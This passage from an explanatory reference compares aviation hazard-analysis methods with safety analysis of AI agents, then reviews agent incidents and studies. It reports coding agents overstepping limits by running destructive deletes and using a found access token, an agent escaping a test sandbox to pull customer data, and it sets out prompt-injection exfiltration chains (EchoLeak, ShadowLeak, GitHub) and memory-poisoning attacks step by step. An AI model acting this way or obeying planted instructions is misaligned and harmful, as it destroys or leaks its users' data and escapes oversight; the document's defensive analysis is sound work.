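Fleming and colleagues' comparison used the wheel brake example from ARP 4761, the SAE standard that ARP4761A has since replaced. Leveson's team at MIT published a longer report on the same comparison in 2014. Fabre (2014) quoted the report's conclusion in *A comparison of STPA and ARP 4761*, a message to a mailing list for safety engineers. The MIT team found hazards that the standard's process omitted, particularly ones involving software, human factors and operations. They presented STPA as "one possibility" for a broader kind of analysis, and accepted that engineers would still need the later steps that verify software and hardware.

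Squair (2014), replying on the list, pointed out that the team had compared STPA with a printed example. Critics had identified problems with that example in 1999, and Squair didn't think it served the standard well. Engineers who followed the same standard on a real aircraft might have found some of the missing hazards. But Squair agreed that the standard concentrates on failures, as its own instructions for FHA show.

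In the same discussion, Ladkin (2014), a professor at the University of Bielefeld, considered reworking an example a normal way to compare methods, but was wary of generalising from it. He noted that a common response to papers that do this is that any doctoral student can improve a technique to do better on a chosen example.

STPA has also done worse in such a comparison. Ladkin recalled that in 2010 the computer scientist Daniel Jackson analysed an example from Leveson's book in Alloy, the formal language that Doshi and colleagues later used for the calendar agent, and found problems that STPA had not. A member of Ladkin's group then began another analysis and found some that Jackson seemed to have missed. The last analyst has an advantage because they can see what the others overlooked.

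Ladkin nevertheless agreed with the MIT team that traditional methods miss important hazards, and he gave examples from real aircraft. In 2005 a Boeing 777 flying out of Perth pitched up and down without a command from the pilots, because of a software error that the usual analysis hadn't found. In 2008 a similar event on an Airbus A330 injured people on board, after the flight control computer accepted bursts of false data from a faulty unit.

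But he thought engineers could improve a great deal without learning a new theory of accidents. Traditional FMEA has no reliable way to check whether an analysis is complete, and he suggested adding one. The calendar worksheet has a partial check, since anyone can see an empty row, but it doesn't show whether a block is missing.

Bozzano and colleagues' work with Boeing engineers shows how much a more thorough search for failures can add. They used a more elaborate brake design from a later SAE document and did not compare their method with STPA. They gave a computer a precise description of each version of the brakes, including 33 ways parts of the later versions could fail. The computer then checked whether the design met its requirements and worked out which combinations of faults would cause it to violate them.

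One check revealed a flaw in the second version of the design. The accumulator, which stores pressure for emergency braking, was on the wrong side of the selector valve, so a fault in it could apply the brakes unintentionally. SAE's example does not report this flaw until the third version, after its fictional engineers had already compared the cost and upkeep of different control units for the flawed system.

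The computer also completed 3,089 of the 3,150 fault trees the researchers started. For the final version, it found no single fault that would disable all the wheel brakes, but six pairs and 627 sets of three that would. Few people could list 627 combinations by hand without missing any, so some of what traditional analysis overlooks comes from limited patience, which a computer can help with.

The computer searched only for violations of the requirements that people had given it, so it couldn't make up for a missing requirement. Its model also left out the phases of flight and assumed that the accumulator never ran out of pressure. Most of the human and operational hazards that the MIT team reported would lie outside such a model. Building the model was still useful, because the researchers discovered that SAE's example left out important information and had to ask brake experts to supply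 it.

### A trial by aviation regulators

Thomas and Van Houdt (2024) describe a larger, FAA-sponsored test in *Evaluation of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for Improving Aviation Safety*. The FAA reissued their July 2024 report in May 2025 with an administrative correction. Roughly 20 experts took part in the test, from the FAA, its European and Brazilian counterparts (EASA and ANAC), the UN's civil aviation organisation (ICAO) and NASA.

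The trial went like this:

1. The experts discussed what was wrong with current safety assessment and wrote down the questions they wanted answered about STPA.
2. They took a short course in STPA and practised it in workshops.
3. They applied it to real aircraft systems that regulators had already approved on the basis of standard methods.
4. They compared their findings with the original assessments and with records of what had gone wrong in service, which they hadn't seen before.
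5. They answered a survey.

Using service records is an improvement on reworking a textbook example because the records document what happened, so nobody has to rely on an analyst's opinion about whether a hazard is realistic.

*Regulator Evaluations of STPA in Aviation* (vanHoudt and Thomas, 2025), a set of slides about the same project, describes one of the systems, software that guards against an engine stuck at high thrust. If an engine sticks during a rejected take-off, the software shuts it down so that the aircraft doesn't run off the runway. Shutting down the engine in flight could be disastrous, so the analysts asked why the software might do that, and in particular how it could receive misleading feedback when nothing had failed.

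Part of the answer involves the thrust levers. The software looks for an engine that is producing high thrust when the pilots have asked for low thrust. An engine needs time to slow down, so a pilot who pulls the levers back quickly could presumably produce the same readings for a moment. The slides list three serious flaws in systems already in service, each of which could shut down both engines:

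- two failures that together had an unexpected effect on the software
- a single failure that affected several software systems
- an interaction between three systems, with no failure at all, when a pilot moved the levers faster than usual in certain conditions

Both engines did shut down on aircraft with this kind of software, in 2016 and 2018, but nobody was hurt. In 2018, the aircraft had landed and was stuck on the runway because the crew couldn't restart the engines. Maintenance staff couldn't locate the problem, since no component had failed. According to vanHoudt and Thomas, the flaws behind both events exactly matched the ones analysts had found with STPA.

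This is better evidence for Leveson's position than the brake example, because something that engineers had checked and regulators had approved went wrong with every component intact. The experts concluded that regulators already know about losses in which nothing fails but have no recognised way of dealing with them. Some recommended requiring manufacturers to analyse such losses. One participant thought STPA was possibly the only method that could find them systematically. That is too strong, because the UK Ministry of Defence's prompts for functional analysis, for example, already include hazards from a function that is working normally.

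The other two flaws began with failures, which FMEA and fault trees are meant to trace. VanHoudt and Thomas add that the design violated existing regulations and that people had overlooked this. So the trial may have exposed poor use of the old methods as well as gaps in them.

It also didn't have another team repeat the FMEA, which was needed to separate the effect of STPA from the effect of a second review. A second team looking at an approved system will probably find something new, whatever method it uses. The organisers also don't explain how they chose the systems. If they picked one because it was known to have shut down both engines, it was a promising place to look for flaws, even though the experts hadn't heard about the incidents.

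The survey results are very favourable to STPA:

| Question | Yes | No | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is STPA a stronger way to identify critical assumptions about human factors? | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Does it add something for future technologies, such as greater autonomy? | 87% | 0% | 13% |
| Should safety assessment include it? | 87% | 0% | 13% |
| Will safety assessment include it? | 75% | 12% | 13% |
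| Would it catch the 737 MAX's problems more reliably than current practice? | 69% | 6% | 25% |

These percentages fit a group of 16 people, in which 6% is one person. They reflect the participants' judgement, which was probably generous. Thomas, who wrote the STPA handbook with Leveson, was one of the project's two leaders, and Van Houdt was one of its sponsors at the FAA. The participants had just spent time learning the method from people who believed in it. Nobody asked them for their agencies' official positions. Thomas and Van Houdt acknowledge that the projects were limited in scope and that the trial didn't cover a full aircraft certification. They don't say how many hours the analysis took or how many of its warnings turned out to be unimportant.

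An appendix summarises 60 earlier uses of STPA in aviation, almost all of them successes. Most come from presentations at STPA workshops, where a company that had tried the method and given up would have had little reason to speak. But a few are relevant to questions that the smaller studies left open.

The comparisons disagree about speed. L3Harris, a defence and aerospace company, reported in 2020 that STPA identified relevant hazards six times faster than standard techniques. The students in Stuttgart found it slower. Experience is a likely explanation, since L3Harris also said that effective training was difficult without expert instructors.

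Another is coordination. In a 2017 study by MIT and the US Air Force, one team used STPA and another used FHA to analyse an unmanned aircraft that has to detect and avoid other traffic. The researchers distinguished nine types of unsafe coordination between controllers, and the FHA did not cover five of them. The calendar worksheet similarly missed the problem of two scheduling agents that keep undoing each other's changes. But the study set out to extend STPA to coordination, so STPA's good performance on that list of types is unsurprising.

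In 2022, engineers at the helicopter maker Bell tried to add the hazards they had found with STPA to their existing FHA, but some didn't fit because the FHA allowed only certain kinds of cause. A team that uses both methods on an agent should probably include a free-text column in its worksheet.

### The 737 MAX in hindsight

The survey question about the Boeing 737 MAX concerned two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, which killed 346 people. On each flight, a sensor gave a false reading of the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. A software function called MCAS was meant to push the nose down when that angle became too steep. It relied on that sensor alone and pushed the nose down repeatedly.

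Boeing's functional hazard assessment included an unwanted activation of MCAS. The US National Transportation Safety Board found in 2019 that Boeing had rated it as major, two classes below catastrophic, on the assumption that pilots would recognise the problem and counter it. Boeing had tested the nose-down movement in a simulator, but without the other effects of a faulty sensor, such as a stall warning and alerts about speed and altitude, which the pilots on the real flights had to deal with at the same time.

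Many pilots had also never heard of MCAS. The House Transportation Committee released an email from January 2017 in which a Boeing employee asked the FAA to delete MCAS from a draft document about the differences between the MAX and the previous 737. The employee wrote that Boeing had decided to leave it out of the pilots' manual and computer-based training because it was "way outside the normal operating envelope". That was when MCAS was supposed to operate, but a false reading could set it off during an ordinary climb.

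A block-by-block worksheet would list this hazard under unrequested output from MCAS. Boeing's assessment had an equivalent entry, so the main error was in the severity rating. The rating then influenced the design, because no single failure is allowed to cause a catastrophe, but a function whose failure is rated major can depend on one sensor.

STPA might have helped in two ways. Its analysts disregard safeguards when they list unsafe commands, so the crew's expected reaction can't make a command look less serious. They also treat the pilots as controllers and ask what feedback the pilots would have, which could have led someone to notice the confusing mixture of alarms. But a team convinced that any trained pilot would react within seconds could have made the same assumption in an STPA analysis.

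The survey isn't conclusive. Eleven of the 16 participants thought that STPA would catch the problems more reliably, one disagreed and four gave no answer. The discussions of the accidents overran, so some participants missed part of them. All the participants already knew about the accidents. Thomas and Van Houdt also mention regulators and industry groups that used STPA to identify the MAX's weaknesses, in some cases before receiving the investigators' findings. They don't give details, and these groups presumably knew that the aircraft had crashed.

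The same error is easy to make with the calendar agent, where the confirmation step has the same role as the pilots. An analyst might rate the medical email as marginal because the user will read it before it goes out. It would be safer to rate every row as if the user approved everything, and to list the confirmation under safeguards. The team should then test the confirmation in realistic conditions, with a tired user, several requests in a row and a proposed email that looks harmless at first glance.

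### From brakes and engines to agents

The car study perhaps has the most useful result for someone analysing an agent, although only two people did the work. Fewer than half of the 30 hazards appeared on both lists, so a second search was worth the effort. For the calendar agent, one person could fill in the 40 rows of the worksheet while another went through the 24 combinations of command and type that STPA requires. They should compare notes only when both have finished. Two people with two copies of the worksheet might do just as well, but none of these studies tested that.

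The studies don't support replacing the worksheet with STPA. People using the worksheet found about as many hazards in the car, and novices can finish it sooner. But an agent that works alongside other agents, or relies on a person to catch its mistakes, resembles the cases where STPA seems to have done best. For such an agent, the second search should start with the commands, even if there isn't time to finish it.

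It is uncertain how far these findings apply to AI agents. A brake controller has a short list of commands, and engineers can specify when it should give each one. A language model can combine its tools in ways nobody planned, and it may respond differently to the same request on different days. More unexpected interactions would favour STPA, but developers change agents much more often than aircraft, which favours a method they can repeat quickly.

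The comparisons also barely tested the security engineers' approach. The experiments with students and STRIDE compared two versions of the same method, and nobody in the studies of cars and aircraft traced untrusted data from its source to a harmful action. A car's sensor can send the brake controller a false reading but not written instructions that it might follow, so results from such systems are of very little use in judging which method is best at finding prompt injection.

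Researchers could run a fair test on agents with fairly modest resources. They could give several teams the same agent and the same number of hours, and have some use the worksheet, some use STPA and some trace untrusted data. One group should do the worksheet twice, to measure what a second pass adds on its own. The researchers could then run the agent thousands of times with a simulated calendar, including some malicious invitations, and record which harms occurred. Each team's score would depend on how many of the serious harms it had predicted and how many of its warnings were about harms that never occurred.

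## Harm from tools that each work as intended

One of the flaws examined in the aviation regulators' trial could shut down both of an aircraft's engines without any component failing. If AI agents also cause most of their harm when nothing has failed, a worksheet that starts every row with a failure will miss most of that harm.

### Forty rows and 3.2 million sequences

The calendar agent's eight blocks and five prompts give 40 single failures. But two blocks can fail on the same day. There are 28 ways to choose two of the eight, and each of the two can fail in five ways:

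28 × 5 × 5 = 700

At ten minutes a row, the pairs would take about three weeks. Sets of three failures in different blocks number 7,000.

Even when nothing fails, an agent with 20 tools that makes five calls in a row can choose from 20⁵ = 3,200,000 sequences. One person working through them at the same pace would need more than 250 years.

The worksheet covers only the 40 single-fault cases, because the analyst introduces one fault at a time and never adds a second, unrelated one. A sequence of correct calls gets no row, because it contains no failure to list in the failure column.

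The pairs of failures that matter most are those in which one failure disables the safeguard against the other. In the medical email case, the model wrote private details into the text, and the confirmation step didn't show the text to the user. An analyst can find many of these pairs by asking, for each row, what would happen if its safeguard weren't working, which adds 40 questions instead of 700 rows.

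The 3.2 million figure also exaggerates the problem, since most of those sequences are harmless and many are pointless, such as reading the same calendar five times. The calendar agent, with only three tools, has 243 sequences. But the count doesn't include differences in what goes into each call, and a harmless email and a disastrous one use the same tool. The figure suggests that nobody can check the sequences by hand, but we need evidence to know how many of them do harm.

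### A rule for coding incidents

Eight cases from 2025 and 2026 give a rough idea. The coding is this reference's own, and it follows three rules:

- A conventional part, such as a tool, filter or file, failed if it was missing or did something its makers hadn't intended. A bad design that worked as designed doesn't count.
- The model failed if its tool requests didn't serve the user's request, which is the job that the block table gives it.
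- A competent worksheet had a row for the case if the five prompts would have led to the loss, using a diagram that the owners could have drawn the day before. "Partly" means that the failure would be there but its real effect, or one of the blocks, probably wouldn't.

The third judgement is the least reliable, because anyone who knows that an agent deleted a database can easily imagine a row about deletion. Nobody has repeated the coding independently, and well-documented cases aren't a random sample. Four of the eight cases are attacks, and researchers staged three of those.

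### Instructions from strangers

The security company Invariant Labs staged the GitHub case mentioned earlier, using demonstration repositories, and described it in *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025). An outsider opened an issue on the user's public repository and put instructions in the text. The user asked an agent running on Claude 4 Opus to look at the open issues. The agent read the issue, then read the user's private repositories and published details from them in a public pull request, including the user's salary and a plan to move to South America.

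Every tool worked as intended. Invariant Labs says the server connecting the agent to GitHub had no flaw in its code, and Heise's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* also reports that the demonstration didn't rely on a bug there. By default the program asks the user to approve each tool call, but Invariant Labs notes that many users choose "Always Allow". The failure was in the model, and this case exactly matches the calendar worksheet's row about a stranger's invitation.

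A few months later, GitHub (2025) announced that its server would scan tool calls involving public repositories for credentials. This blocks one common kind of leak, but a scanner that looks for passwords and access tokens would presumably miss a salary.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes a similar attack called ShadowLeak. Researchers connected ChatGPT's Deep Research to a Gmail account and let it browse the web. An email with hidden instructions made Deep Research collect sensitive data from the inbox and visit a web address that carried the data to the attacker. The attack worked every time in repeated controlled tests. The request came from the service's own computers, so a company monitoring its employees' browsers and laptops might see nothing, even if its monitoring worked correctly.

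EchoLeak is a mixed case. It was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions using their emails and files. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, give the sequence:

1. An outsider sends an employee an email that reads like ordinary business but contains instructions for Copilot. A classifier that should detect such instructions misses them.
2. The employee later asks Copilot a question, and Copilot retrieves the email along with internal documents.
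3. Copilot's answer includes an image whose web address contains confidential details. A filter that should remove outside links doesn't recognise the format.
4. The employee's program loads the image automatically. A security policy blocks unknown sites but permits a Microsoft Teams service, which fetches the outside address and so delivers the details to the attacker.

The classifier and the link filter failed, but the image loader, the security policy and the Teams service worked as their designers had intended. Microsoft had plainly foreseen the hazard, since it had built a classifier against it, so it already had, in effect, the row that a hazard analysis would have added. That wasn't enough, because every safeguard had a gap.

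The security company Aim Security found the flaw in January 2025 and reported it privately. Microsoft fixed it in May, and there was no evidence that anyone had exploited it. Microsoft rated its severity 9.3 out of 10, or critical, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5.

An attack of this kind may have reached real users in February 2026. The developers of Cline, an AI coding tool, had an agent sort incoming issues on GitHub. According to SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised*, anybody could trigger the agent by opening an issue, and the agent had permission to run commands and edit files. Security researcher Adnan Khan found that instructions placed in an issue could lead to the theft of the tokens used to publish new versions of Cline.

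On 17 February, someone with such a token released a version of Cline that silently installed another program, OpenClaw. That version stayed available for about eight hours. The Hacker News (2026) reports that nobody knew who was responsible, and quotes a researcher who considered the impact low because OpenClaw isn't malicious. If the attacker did get in through the issue agent, no tool failed, because the agent's permissions worked as the developers had set them, though they were far too broad.

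### Deleted databases and leaked passwords

Alexey Grigorev, an engineer who writes as alexeyondata, lost the database behind an online course platform with no attacker involved. His post *How I Dropped Our Production Database* describes the loss in unusual detail. He managed his servers with Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud infrastructure and keeps a state file listing everything it has created. On 26 February 2026, he was working on a new computer and had left the state file on the old one.

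1. He asked Claude Code, a coding agent, to deploy a new website. Without the state file, Terraform treated the existing servers as if they didn't exist and started to build duplicates.
2. Grigorev noticed, stopped the run, and told the agent to delete only the duplicates.
3. Meanwhile he copied the old state file to the new computer, so that the agent could compare the two sets of servers. The agent put the old file in place of the current one.
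4. Unable to finish deleting the duplicates individually, the agent proposed Terraform's `destroy` command as a cleaner way. Grigorev thought this sounded logical and didn't stop it.
5. Terraform deleted everything on the old list, which was the whole live platform. The automatic backups went too.

Amazon's support staff found a copy that Grigorev couldn't see, and restored the database a day later. One table alone had 1,943,200 rows.

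Fortune (2026) gives the root cause as a small setup mistake on a new laptop, which is true but incomplete. A worksheet would probably have had a row for a missing state file, with restoring the file as the natural safeguard, but restoring it made the `destroy` command dangerous. If the newer file had stayed in place, the command should have removed only the duplicates.

Two months later, a coding agent deleted the live database that the company PocketOS kept on Railway, a hosting service. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page dates the deletion to 24 April 2026 and identifies the agent as Cursor, reportedly running Claude Opus 4.6. Abdelwahab gives Railway's account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. While trying to fix something unrelated, the agent found an access token on the user's computer and used it to request the deletion. Railway's API carried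 out the request immediately, as it would have for any valid token. On Railway's website, the same deletion would have waited 48 hours so that the user could change their mind.

PocketOS's founder, quoted in The Daily WTF, had created the token to add and remove web domains and didn't know it could delete anything. Abdelwahab confirms that the token gave access to the whole account and concedes that Railway hadn't made it obvious that users could choose narrower tokens. Railway recovered all the data.

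A worksheet on this agent would probably have listed an unrequested deletion under the model. But the analyst would have looked at the tools the agent was meant to have, and Railway's deletion command wasn't one of them; the agent gained access to it by finding the token. The case therefore counts only as "partly" covered.

*A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes another improvised step. During a routine code review, a coding assistant couldn't find its configuration file, so it read all the computer's stored variables instead and leaked passwords that were in use. An ordinary program usually stops with an error when it can't find a file. An analyst filling in "no output" for the configuration file would therefore tend to write "the review stops" under effects and miss the leak.

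Grigorev's agent also caused trouble by finding a way round an obstacle. Agents are useful partly because they can do this, but it makes the effects of a small fault hard to predict.

In the last case, by contrast, the barriers themselves failed. In October 2026, an agent got into an internal sales tool at WorkOS, which makes software for developers, and retrieved customer records in bulk. Bot Mutiny's *WorkOS AI Agent Escaped Sandbox, Pulled Customer Data* (2026) relays the company's explanation that the agent had escaped an isolated environment where a researcher was testing its hacking skills. WorkOS listed four gaps in its own security that let the agent in. In a block-by-block analysis, "output to the wrong recipient" would have been an obvious row to include under the test environment.

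| Case | Attacker | Did a conventional part fail? | Did the model fail? | Row in a competent worksheet? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub repositories | Yes, staged | No | Yes | Yes |
| ShadowLeak | Yes, staged | No | Yes | Yes |
| EchoLeak | Yes, staged | Yes: classifier and link filter | Yes | Yes |
| Cline | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Course platform | No | Yes: missing state file, restored before the deletion | Yes | Partly |
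| PocketOS | No | No | Yes | Partly |
| Leaked passwords | No | Yes: missing configuration file | Yes | Partly |
| WorkOS | No | Yes: test environment and access controls | Yes | Yes |

In four of the eight cases, every conventional part worked as intended. The model failed in all eight, but only because its duty to serve the user is so broad. If that duty is too vague to count as a specification, the harm in those four cases occurred without a broken block. Much of the disagreement between Leveson's supporters and the worksheet's defenders is about whether it counts.

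Perhaps surprisingly, the worksheet did better on attacks than on accidents. One row about a model following a stranger's text covers all four attacks, because they share a pattern that security engineers have known about for years. The accidents have less in common. They may also be frequent. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which agents did damage with no attacker involved, though Cyera sells protection against such damage, and a case without an attacker may still involve a part that failed. Deletions are still being reported. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* describes an agent with access to a production server that reportedly erased a finished television season.

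### Experiments in which every tool works

Incidents can't show how often an agent does harm with tools that work as intended, because nobody counts the uneventful runs. Researchers can measure that rate in experiments, at least for the situations they choose to set up.

*Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More* (Qiao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studies leaks that come from combining facts. In its example, a user asks an assistant to prepare a weekly expense report for a manager. The bank statement has a restaurant charge, the calendar has a matching lunch, the other guest appears in the user's contacts as a recruiter for a competitor, and the search history includes a query about whether non-compete clauses are valid. None of these reveals much alone. The assistant combines them and tells the manager that the user may be looking for another job.

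The researchers built 1,000 artificial tasks like this, working backwards from a private conclusion in each. They split the evidence for the conclusion into two to five pieces and put each piece in a different tool's output, next to information the task required. They then added irrelevant tools until each task had six. The model chose tools from their descriptions, then received prepared results from those tools and wrote its answer. There was no attacker, and the user never asked for the private conclusion.

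Six models completed 98.0% of the tasks on average and revealed the private conclusion in 88.6%. The more tools the evidence came from, the more often they revealed it:

| Tools needed for the task | Tasks completed | Conclusion revealed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 97.3% | 78.7% |
| 3 | 98.3% | 90.9% |
| 4 | 97.1% | 91.4% |
| 5 | 99.2% | 93.4% |

The work didn't require the leak. In one task, two models chose the same tools, received the same results and gave correct answers, but only one disclosed the conclusion. Telling the models to include only what the task required made little difference when they answered without a separate reasoning stage. With reasoning switched on, the same instruction lowered the average for four models to 69.8%, which is still very high.

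Qiao and colleagues stress that these percentages don't estimate how often assistants leak secrets in practice. Every task contained a secret that the model could work out, unlike most real expense reports. The score also counted any mention of the conclusion in the final answer, regardless of who would read it, though telling users something about themselves is often harmless. Language models did most of the scoring, although a manual check of 30% of the tasks agreed with them about 90% of the time.

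Even so, the experiment is a problem for anyone analysing tools individually. An analyst would find no failure to record in the worksheet row for the contacts tool, because the tool returned the right contact. In the model's row, the analyst might mention private information in general terms, but would have to guess which harmless facts become harmful when combined.

Something similar has happened outside the laboratory. *AI agents leak 13K screenshots from 343 tech firms* (Corvin, 2026) reports that coding agents left more than 13,000 screenshots in public repositories, exposing customer records and unreleased features. Taking a screenshot and adding a file to a repository are both routine. *AI agents disclose confidential corporate information* (Business Quarter, 2026) describes a test by the data security company Cyberhaven in which agents disclosed confidential material in 87 of 100 simulated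 business tasks. The agents had permission to publish outside the company, so preventing disclosure depended entirely on the model's judgement.

*STAC* (Li, He and colleagues, 2025) studies actions instead of facts, and assumes a user who means harm. Backing up a document, deleting the original to save space and later clearing out old archives are each sensible, but together they leave no copy. The researchers used language models to generate 483 sequences of two to six tool calls in which every step except the last looked harmless, and checked that each sequence ran in a simulated environment. They then gave an agent a history in which the early steps had already happened, and tried up to three times to get it to take the last one.

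The attacks succeeded in 91.2% of cases on average across eight models. Warning GPT-4.1 to weigh the harms and benefits over the whole conversation reduced the attacks' success rate from 87.4% to 58.6% on the first attempt, but the rate reached 86.7% by the third.

The combination of steps explains only part of the danger. On 390 of the cases, the researchers also asked for the last step directly, without the harmless preparation. That worked 72.8% of the time, against 95.1% with the preparation, so the sequence added about 22 percentage points. An analyst who had only a row for "the agent deletes files it shouldn't" would still have anticipated a large part of the problem.

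The success rate also fell sharply in more realistic conditions. On 32 tasks with real tool servers, where the attacker couldn't see the data in advance, prepared sequences succeeded 35.5% of the time and improvised ones 12.5%. GPT-4.1 both wrote the attack plans and judged the results, and Li and colleagues leave human checks for later work. The models they tested are well behind today's best.

### How far aviation's wider analyses reach

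Defenders of the worksheet can fairly reply that its effects column is meant to cover the whole system, and that an analyst who stops at the edge of the block has done the job badly. Aviation also has separate analyses for harm that spreads or combines. ARP4761A includes a cascading-effects analysis, in which engineers trace one initial failure through each connected system to determine its effect on the aircraft. The common cause analysis described earlier covers harm that combines.

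Common cause analysis would have helped a lot with the two lost databases. In both cases, one command removed the data and the backups the owner was counting on. An analyst who asked what single event could destroy both would have found the answer in Railway's documentation. As PocketOS's founder later pointed out, it stated that "wiping a volume deletes all backups". Grigorev wrote that he hadn't expected his backups to disappear with the database and hadn't fully tested whether he could restore them. He now keeps copies that Terraform doesn't manage and automatically restores one every night to check that it works.

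The same analysis is useful for EchoLeak, with one adjustment. Suppose that Copilot's classifier, link filter and security policy each stopped 95% of attacks, and that they failed independently. The chance of getting past all three would be

0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.000125

or one in 8,000. But Aim Security found a way past each safeguard in turn and then combined them in one email. For an attacker who can do that, the chance is close to one. A determined attacker is in effect a common cause, and an analyst has to add it to aviation's list.

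Cascading-effects analysis has more trouble. It has to start from a failure, so it can't be used when two scheduling agents keep moving the same meeting or an assistant combines four correct facts. Each step also has to be reasonably predictable. A loss of hydraulic pressure affects the brakes in much the same way each time, but once a fault enters an agent's context, the next step depends on which tool call the model makes. With 20 tools, following one fault through three further calls gives 20³ = 8,000 branches. *Failure Modes in Agentic AI*, an ICML workshop outline, includes errors that cascade over an agent's run among the failures that tests of single replies often miss.

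Assuming the worst is more practical, and aviation analysts do this with complicated microcircuits. For an agent, this means assuming that the model will eventually make the most harmful call its tools and permissions allow. Instead of examining 3.2 million sequences, the analyst takes the worst call for each of the twenty tools and asks whether anyone could undo the result.

The fixes after the two deletions followed this logic. Railway extended its 48-hour delay to deletions requested by programs, and now delays the deletion of backups too. Grigorev turned on deletion protection and no longer lets agents run Terraform commands. None of these measures depends on knowing why an agent might delete a database, so they should also protect against deletions for reasons nobody has thought of.

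Assuming the worst makes severity ratings less useful for deciding what to fix first, because almost any agent that can delete files or send email will get a high one. The method also depends on a full list of what the agent can reach. For PocketOS, that list had to include a token in a file that the agent wasn't supposed to need. It therefore makes sense to add a row to the worksheet for every password and token on the computer where the agent runs, including those the agent isn't meant to use.

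The approach helps least with leaks like the one in the expense report. In the worst case, an assistant passes all the information it has to whoever reads its output. An analyst who assumed this would have to cut off the assistant's access to the bank statement, the calendar and the contacts, which it needs to write the report. Data-flow labels would keep the job search from the manager, but strict labels would also hold back the restaurant charge, because it comes from the same private records. The user would then have to read the report before releasing it, and notice the sentence about the recruiter.

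## Memory that carries a fault into later sessions

The assistant that guessed at its user's job search had all the facts in front of it at once. With a memory store, an agent can also act on something it read months ago. The calendar agent's diagram shows the store as one box, joined to the loop program by one arrow. But if the agent runs 250 times a year, a note saved in any session can affect every later one, which gives

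250 × 249 ÷ 2 = 31,125

possible routes from an earlier session to a later one. If ten colleagues share the store, there are about 3.1 million routes, and nine-tenths of them lead from one person's session to another's.

Nobody could examine these routes individually. They all pass through a few operations, though, and an analyst can examine those.

### Writing, retrieving and summarising

Products differ in the details, but a typical memory works like this:

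1. When a session starts, the program searches the store for notes related to the user's request and copies the best matches into the context.
2. The agent does its work.
3. Afterwards, something decides what to keep. In some products the model saves notes itself by calling a memory tool. In others, a separate program reads the conversation and picks out facts.
4. From time to time, a language model rewrites the notes to merge duplicates and save space.

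Each operation can introduce a different problem. The search ranks notes by how closely they resemble the request and, as *The Price of Safety* (2026) points out, never checks whether they can be trusted. The writer may save a guess as a fact. Rewriting tends to remove details, and after enough rounds the agent has only a generic version of what happened. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) calls this summarisation drift.

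### A preference the user never had

Here is how a stranger could use the store to redirect the calendar agent's email:

1. On 3 March, an outsider invites the user to a trade fair. The description mentions that the user likes the "events desk" to get a copy of any notice about a moved meeting, and gives an address.
2. The user edits the calendar that afternoon, and the invitation enters the context along with the other events.
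3. The model resolves an unrelated clash correctly. It also saves a note that the user wants the events desk copied in on meeting changes.
4. The user declines the invitation and deletes it.
5. On 24 March, the user agrees to move a meeting with Bob. The program retrieves the note because it concerns meeting changes.
6. The model writes a sensible notice, and `send_email` delivers it to Bob and to the stranger.

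On 24 March every block works correctly. The store returns what the agent saved, the model follows what appears to be the user's preference, and the email tool uses the addresses it received. The only failure happened three weeks earlier, when the model saved a stranger's sentence as the user's preference, and it caused no harm that day. An analyst who traced its effects only to the end of that earlier session would find none to record.

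The worksheet includes a rule that might help, which blocks outside addresses unless the user typed them. But a developer could easily exempt addresses in saved preferences, since users save preferences so they don't have to type them again. The confirmation step would show the extra recipient, but the user might approve it because an events desk sounds harmless.

*MemHarmBench* (Wang, Feng et al., 2026) tested 288 cases much like this one. In the paper's example, an imported note tells an agent to name a different company as the recipient of a reimbursement. The researchers then remove the note, start a new session and ask for a routine expense summary. They tested two agent programs, OpenClaw and Claude Code, each with two models. When an agent had saved a rule planted in outside material, it later followed the rule, finished the task and showed no sign of trouble in an average of 55.71%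 of runs.

That rate excludes runs where the agent never saved the rule. The first task also explicitly asked the agent to adopt a workflow convention, which made saving more likely than an ordinary invitation would. But saved rules lost little of their effect over time. In a separate test with Claude Code and GPT-5, the share of saved rules that the agent followed fell only from 70% to 60% after four unrelated sessions.

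### How often planted memories work

Microsoft attacked an email assistant for its 2025 taxonomy and found that the attack was more effective when the assistant made better use of its memory. The assistant Bryan and colleagues describe ran on GPT-4o and decided for itself what to save. The first email it received contained an instruction to quietly forward its replies about the company's code to an outside address. The researchers then sent 30 ordinary emails, ten of which concerned code and needed a reply.

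The assistant forwarded four of the ten. In the other six cases, it hadn't checked its memory before replying. When the researchers told it to check its memory first, a sensible instruction for any assistant, the forwarding rate rose above 80%. The assistant handled unrelated emails correctly throughout, so a general performance test would not have exposed the attack.

A planted memory works only if the agent saves it, retrieves it and acts on it. Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues measured these stages separately in *Hidden in Memory* (2026). They used documents with hidden text designed to make an assistant save a false fact about its user. The table gives their results for memories meant to change an agent's actions, in tests where a separate program managed the memory and the later task was related to the planted memory. The last column is the product of the three rates, which is how an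 engineer would combine them in a fault tree.

| Model | Saved | Retrieved | Acted on | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 61.5% | 98% | 83% | 50% |
| GPT-5.5 | 46.5% | 96% | 79% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.5% | 94% | 60% | 3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59.0% | 95% | 89% | 50% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 65.0% | 95% | 82% | 51% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 82.5% | 95% | 80% | 63% |

The combined figures that Pulipaka and colleagues report range from 3.0% to 66.0%. Models differ mostly in how often they save the note. Once a false memory is stored, even the most resistant model acts on it more often than not, so developers should probably concentrate on what gets saved. The design of the memory also matters. GPT-5.5 saved 91.5% of the same planted memories when it managed its own notes. For tasks unrelated to the planted memory, retrieval fell to 13–18%.

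Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryDojo*, compared five memory systems with the same model, GPT-5.6-Luna. They put malicious text into one tool result in the first session, then let the agent carry on with ordinary tasks. These are the results when the researchers had tuned the text to each memory system:

| Memory system | What it stores | Agent obeyed in the first session | Agent obeyed in at least one later session |
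|---|---|---|---|
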